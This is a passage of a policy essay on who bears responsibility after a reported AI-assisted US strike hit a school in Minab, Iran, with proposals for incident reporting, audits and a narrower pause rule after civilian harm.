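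The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 seems to have done the hard part of the job, and would be at fault only if the rules required correcting the main database as well as adding a note. The Central Command officers who reportedly took the old label at face value are in a weaker position, because under US doctrine targeting officers are supposed to review intelligence from all sources rather than just accept inherited codes. According to Just Security, the realistic charge would be dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the military code. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but would not have to prove that the officer meant to hit a school.

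The DIA owned the data and controlled the label. It was also responsible for getting any correction to the people who relied on the label, unless another office had that task, which is unclear from the public record. Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so civilian agency staff would face dismissal or a reprimand at most. If the agency gave Iran's navy a low priority because it had limited staff, that choice may have been defensible, but it should then have marked the neglected entries as old so that Central Command knew which ones to check.

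Suppliers are the hardest to assess from outside. If Palantir's software showed the DIA's label as the contract specified, the company did what it had promised. It would be more at fault if it knew that the screen hid the age of a label and told nobody. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), which protects military contractors from lawsuits over a product's design if the product met the government's precise specifications and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about. But a supplier can't warn about uses it doesn't know about. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. The headquarters holds the logs, so it has to share enough of them for a supplier to find faults in its product.

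### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. The manufacturer can't predict what such a machine will do and the user can't control it, so it seems unfair to blame either. With decision aids, the claim is that each party can blame another. The officer can say he or she trusted the software, the supplier that it trusted the database, and the agency that it trusted the officer to check.

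The usual argument is that existing law already assigns responsibility for errors in AI-assisted strikes. A person approves every strike and must verify the target, and the state answers for the result whatever the software did. This argument is mostly right for Minab. Every step in the reported chain fell within somebody's existing duties, and Just Security readily listed who shared the duty to verify.

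However, reviewers who share a duty can all fail at once. Five reviewers who check different evidence, each with an even chance of noticing a mistake, will all miss it about 3% of the time, but if they look only at the same wrong entry, they will miss it every time. Each reviewer can then truthfully say that four colleagues also approved. Just Security makes this point about the lawyers at Central Command. A legal review that started from the DIA's label could not have exposed the error, which indicates a failure of the system more than of one person.

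Past cases without any reported AI fault ended with uneven accountability as well. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid compensation to China, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month but later disciplined nobody. Software probably makes this problem worse, though it did not create it, because it adds suppliers and data owners to the chain of responsibility, many of them outside military law, and lets everyone involved say they relied on the software.

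The claim of a gap is therefore wrong about the state and about legal duties, but it has some merit for individual punishment. A prosecutor can use Article 92 only if the evidence ties the failure to a particular person. A staff can make that possible by recording in advance who last confirmed each target's status, when, and from which image. An officer who approves a target with no such entry, or with one from 2015, then cannot blame a colleague.

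### Incident reporting

The Joint Chiefs' instruction already requires reports of possible violations of the law of war, but by the time there is a possible violation, people have usually died. The instruction wouldn't cover an analyst who notices a school on the next day's target list and has it removed, even though that near miss reveals the same faulty database. A reporting system for decision aids should include such cases, along with the six records listed above, and send reports to an office that neither runs the software nor commands the unit. In the Minab case, Central Command commissioned the investigation and then reviewed its findings.

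*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The case for a pause is strongest when the same fault could affect other targets. The first press reports of the preliminary findings on Minab appeared 11 days after the strike. At the campaign's average pace, US forces would have struck about 3,800 more targets in that time, and any from the same database could have had the same fault.

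A complete halt would be dangerous in a war, and an enemy could try to trigger one by placing civilians near a likely target. A narrower rule would avoid most of these risks. After Minab, Central Command could have kept using Maven against missile launchers it was watching live and paused only strikes on fixed sites that nobody had checked recently. Meanwhile, auditors could have compared a random sample of database entries with new images. If 6 of 200 entries were wrong, a list of 10,000 would probably contain between 140 and 640 wrong ones, and the commander could use that estimate to judge whether Minab was an isolated error or one of hundreds.

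People report mistakes more readily when doing so can't end their careers, but the public also has a right to see negligence punished. The US Air Force addresses both concerns by running two investigations after aircraft accidents. A safety board takes confidential statements to help prevent future crashes, and a separate board collects evidence that courts and the public can use. The same arrangement would suit errors involving decision aids. Both boards could receive the logs, but only the safety board would receive an analyst's confidential admission of having approved targets without reading the files.

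There also needs to be an office that acts on the lessons. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, partly by better mapping where civilians are, and ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Bryant said that cuts to the civilian protection centre had stopped its work on the no-strike lists. That may well have led to deaths, but it doesn't prove that the programme would have saved the school. The analyst's note was already three years old when the programme began, and the Minab entry remained wrong throughout the programme.

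The number of incident reports is a poor measure of whether error investigation works. If staff report 10% of 200 errors in one year and 50% of 100 errors in the next, reports rise from 20 to 50 while errors fall by half. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. A reporting form that records only whether the software malfunctioned would miss that problem. It should also record how long the review took, how many targets were waiting, and what the reviewer would have checked with another ten minutes.
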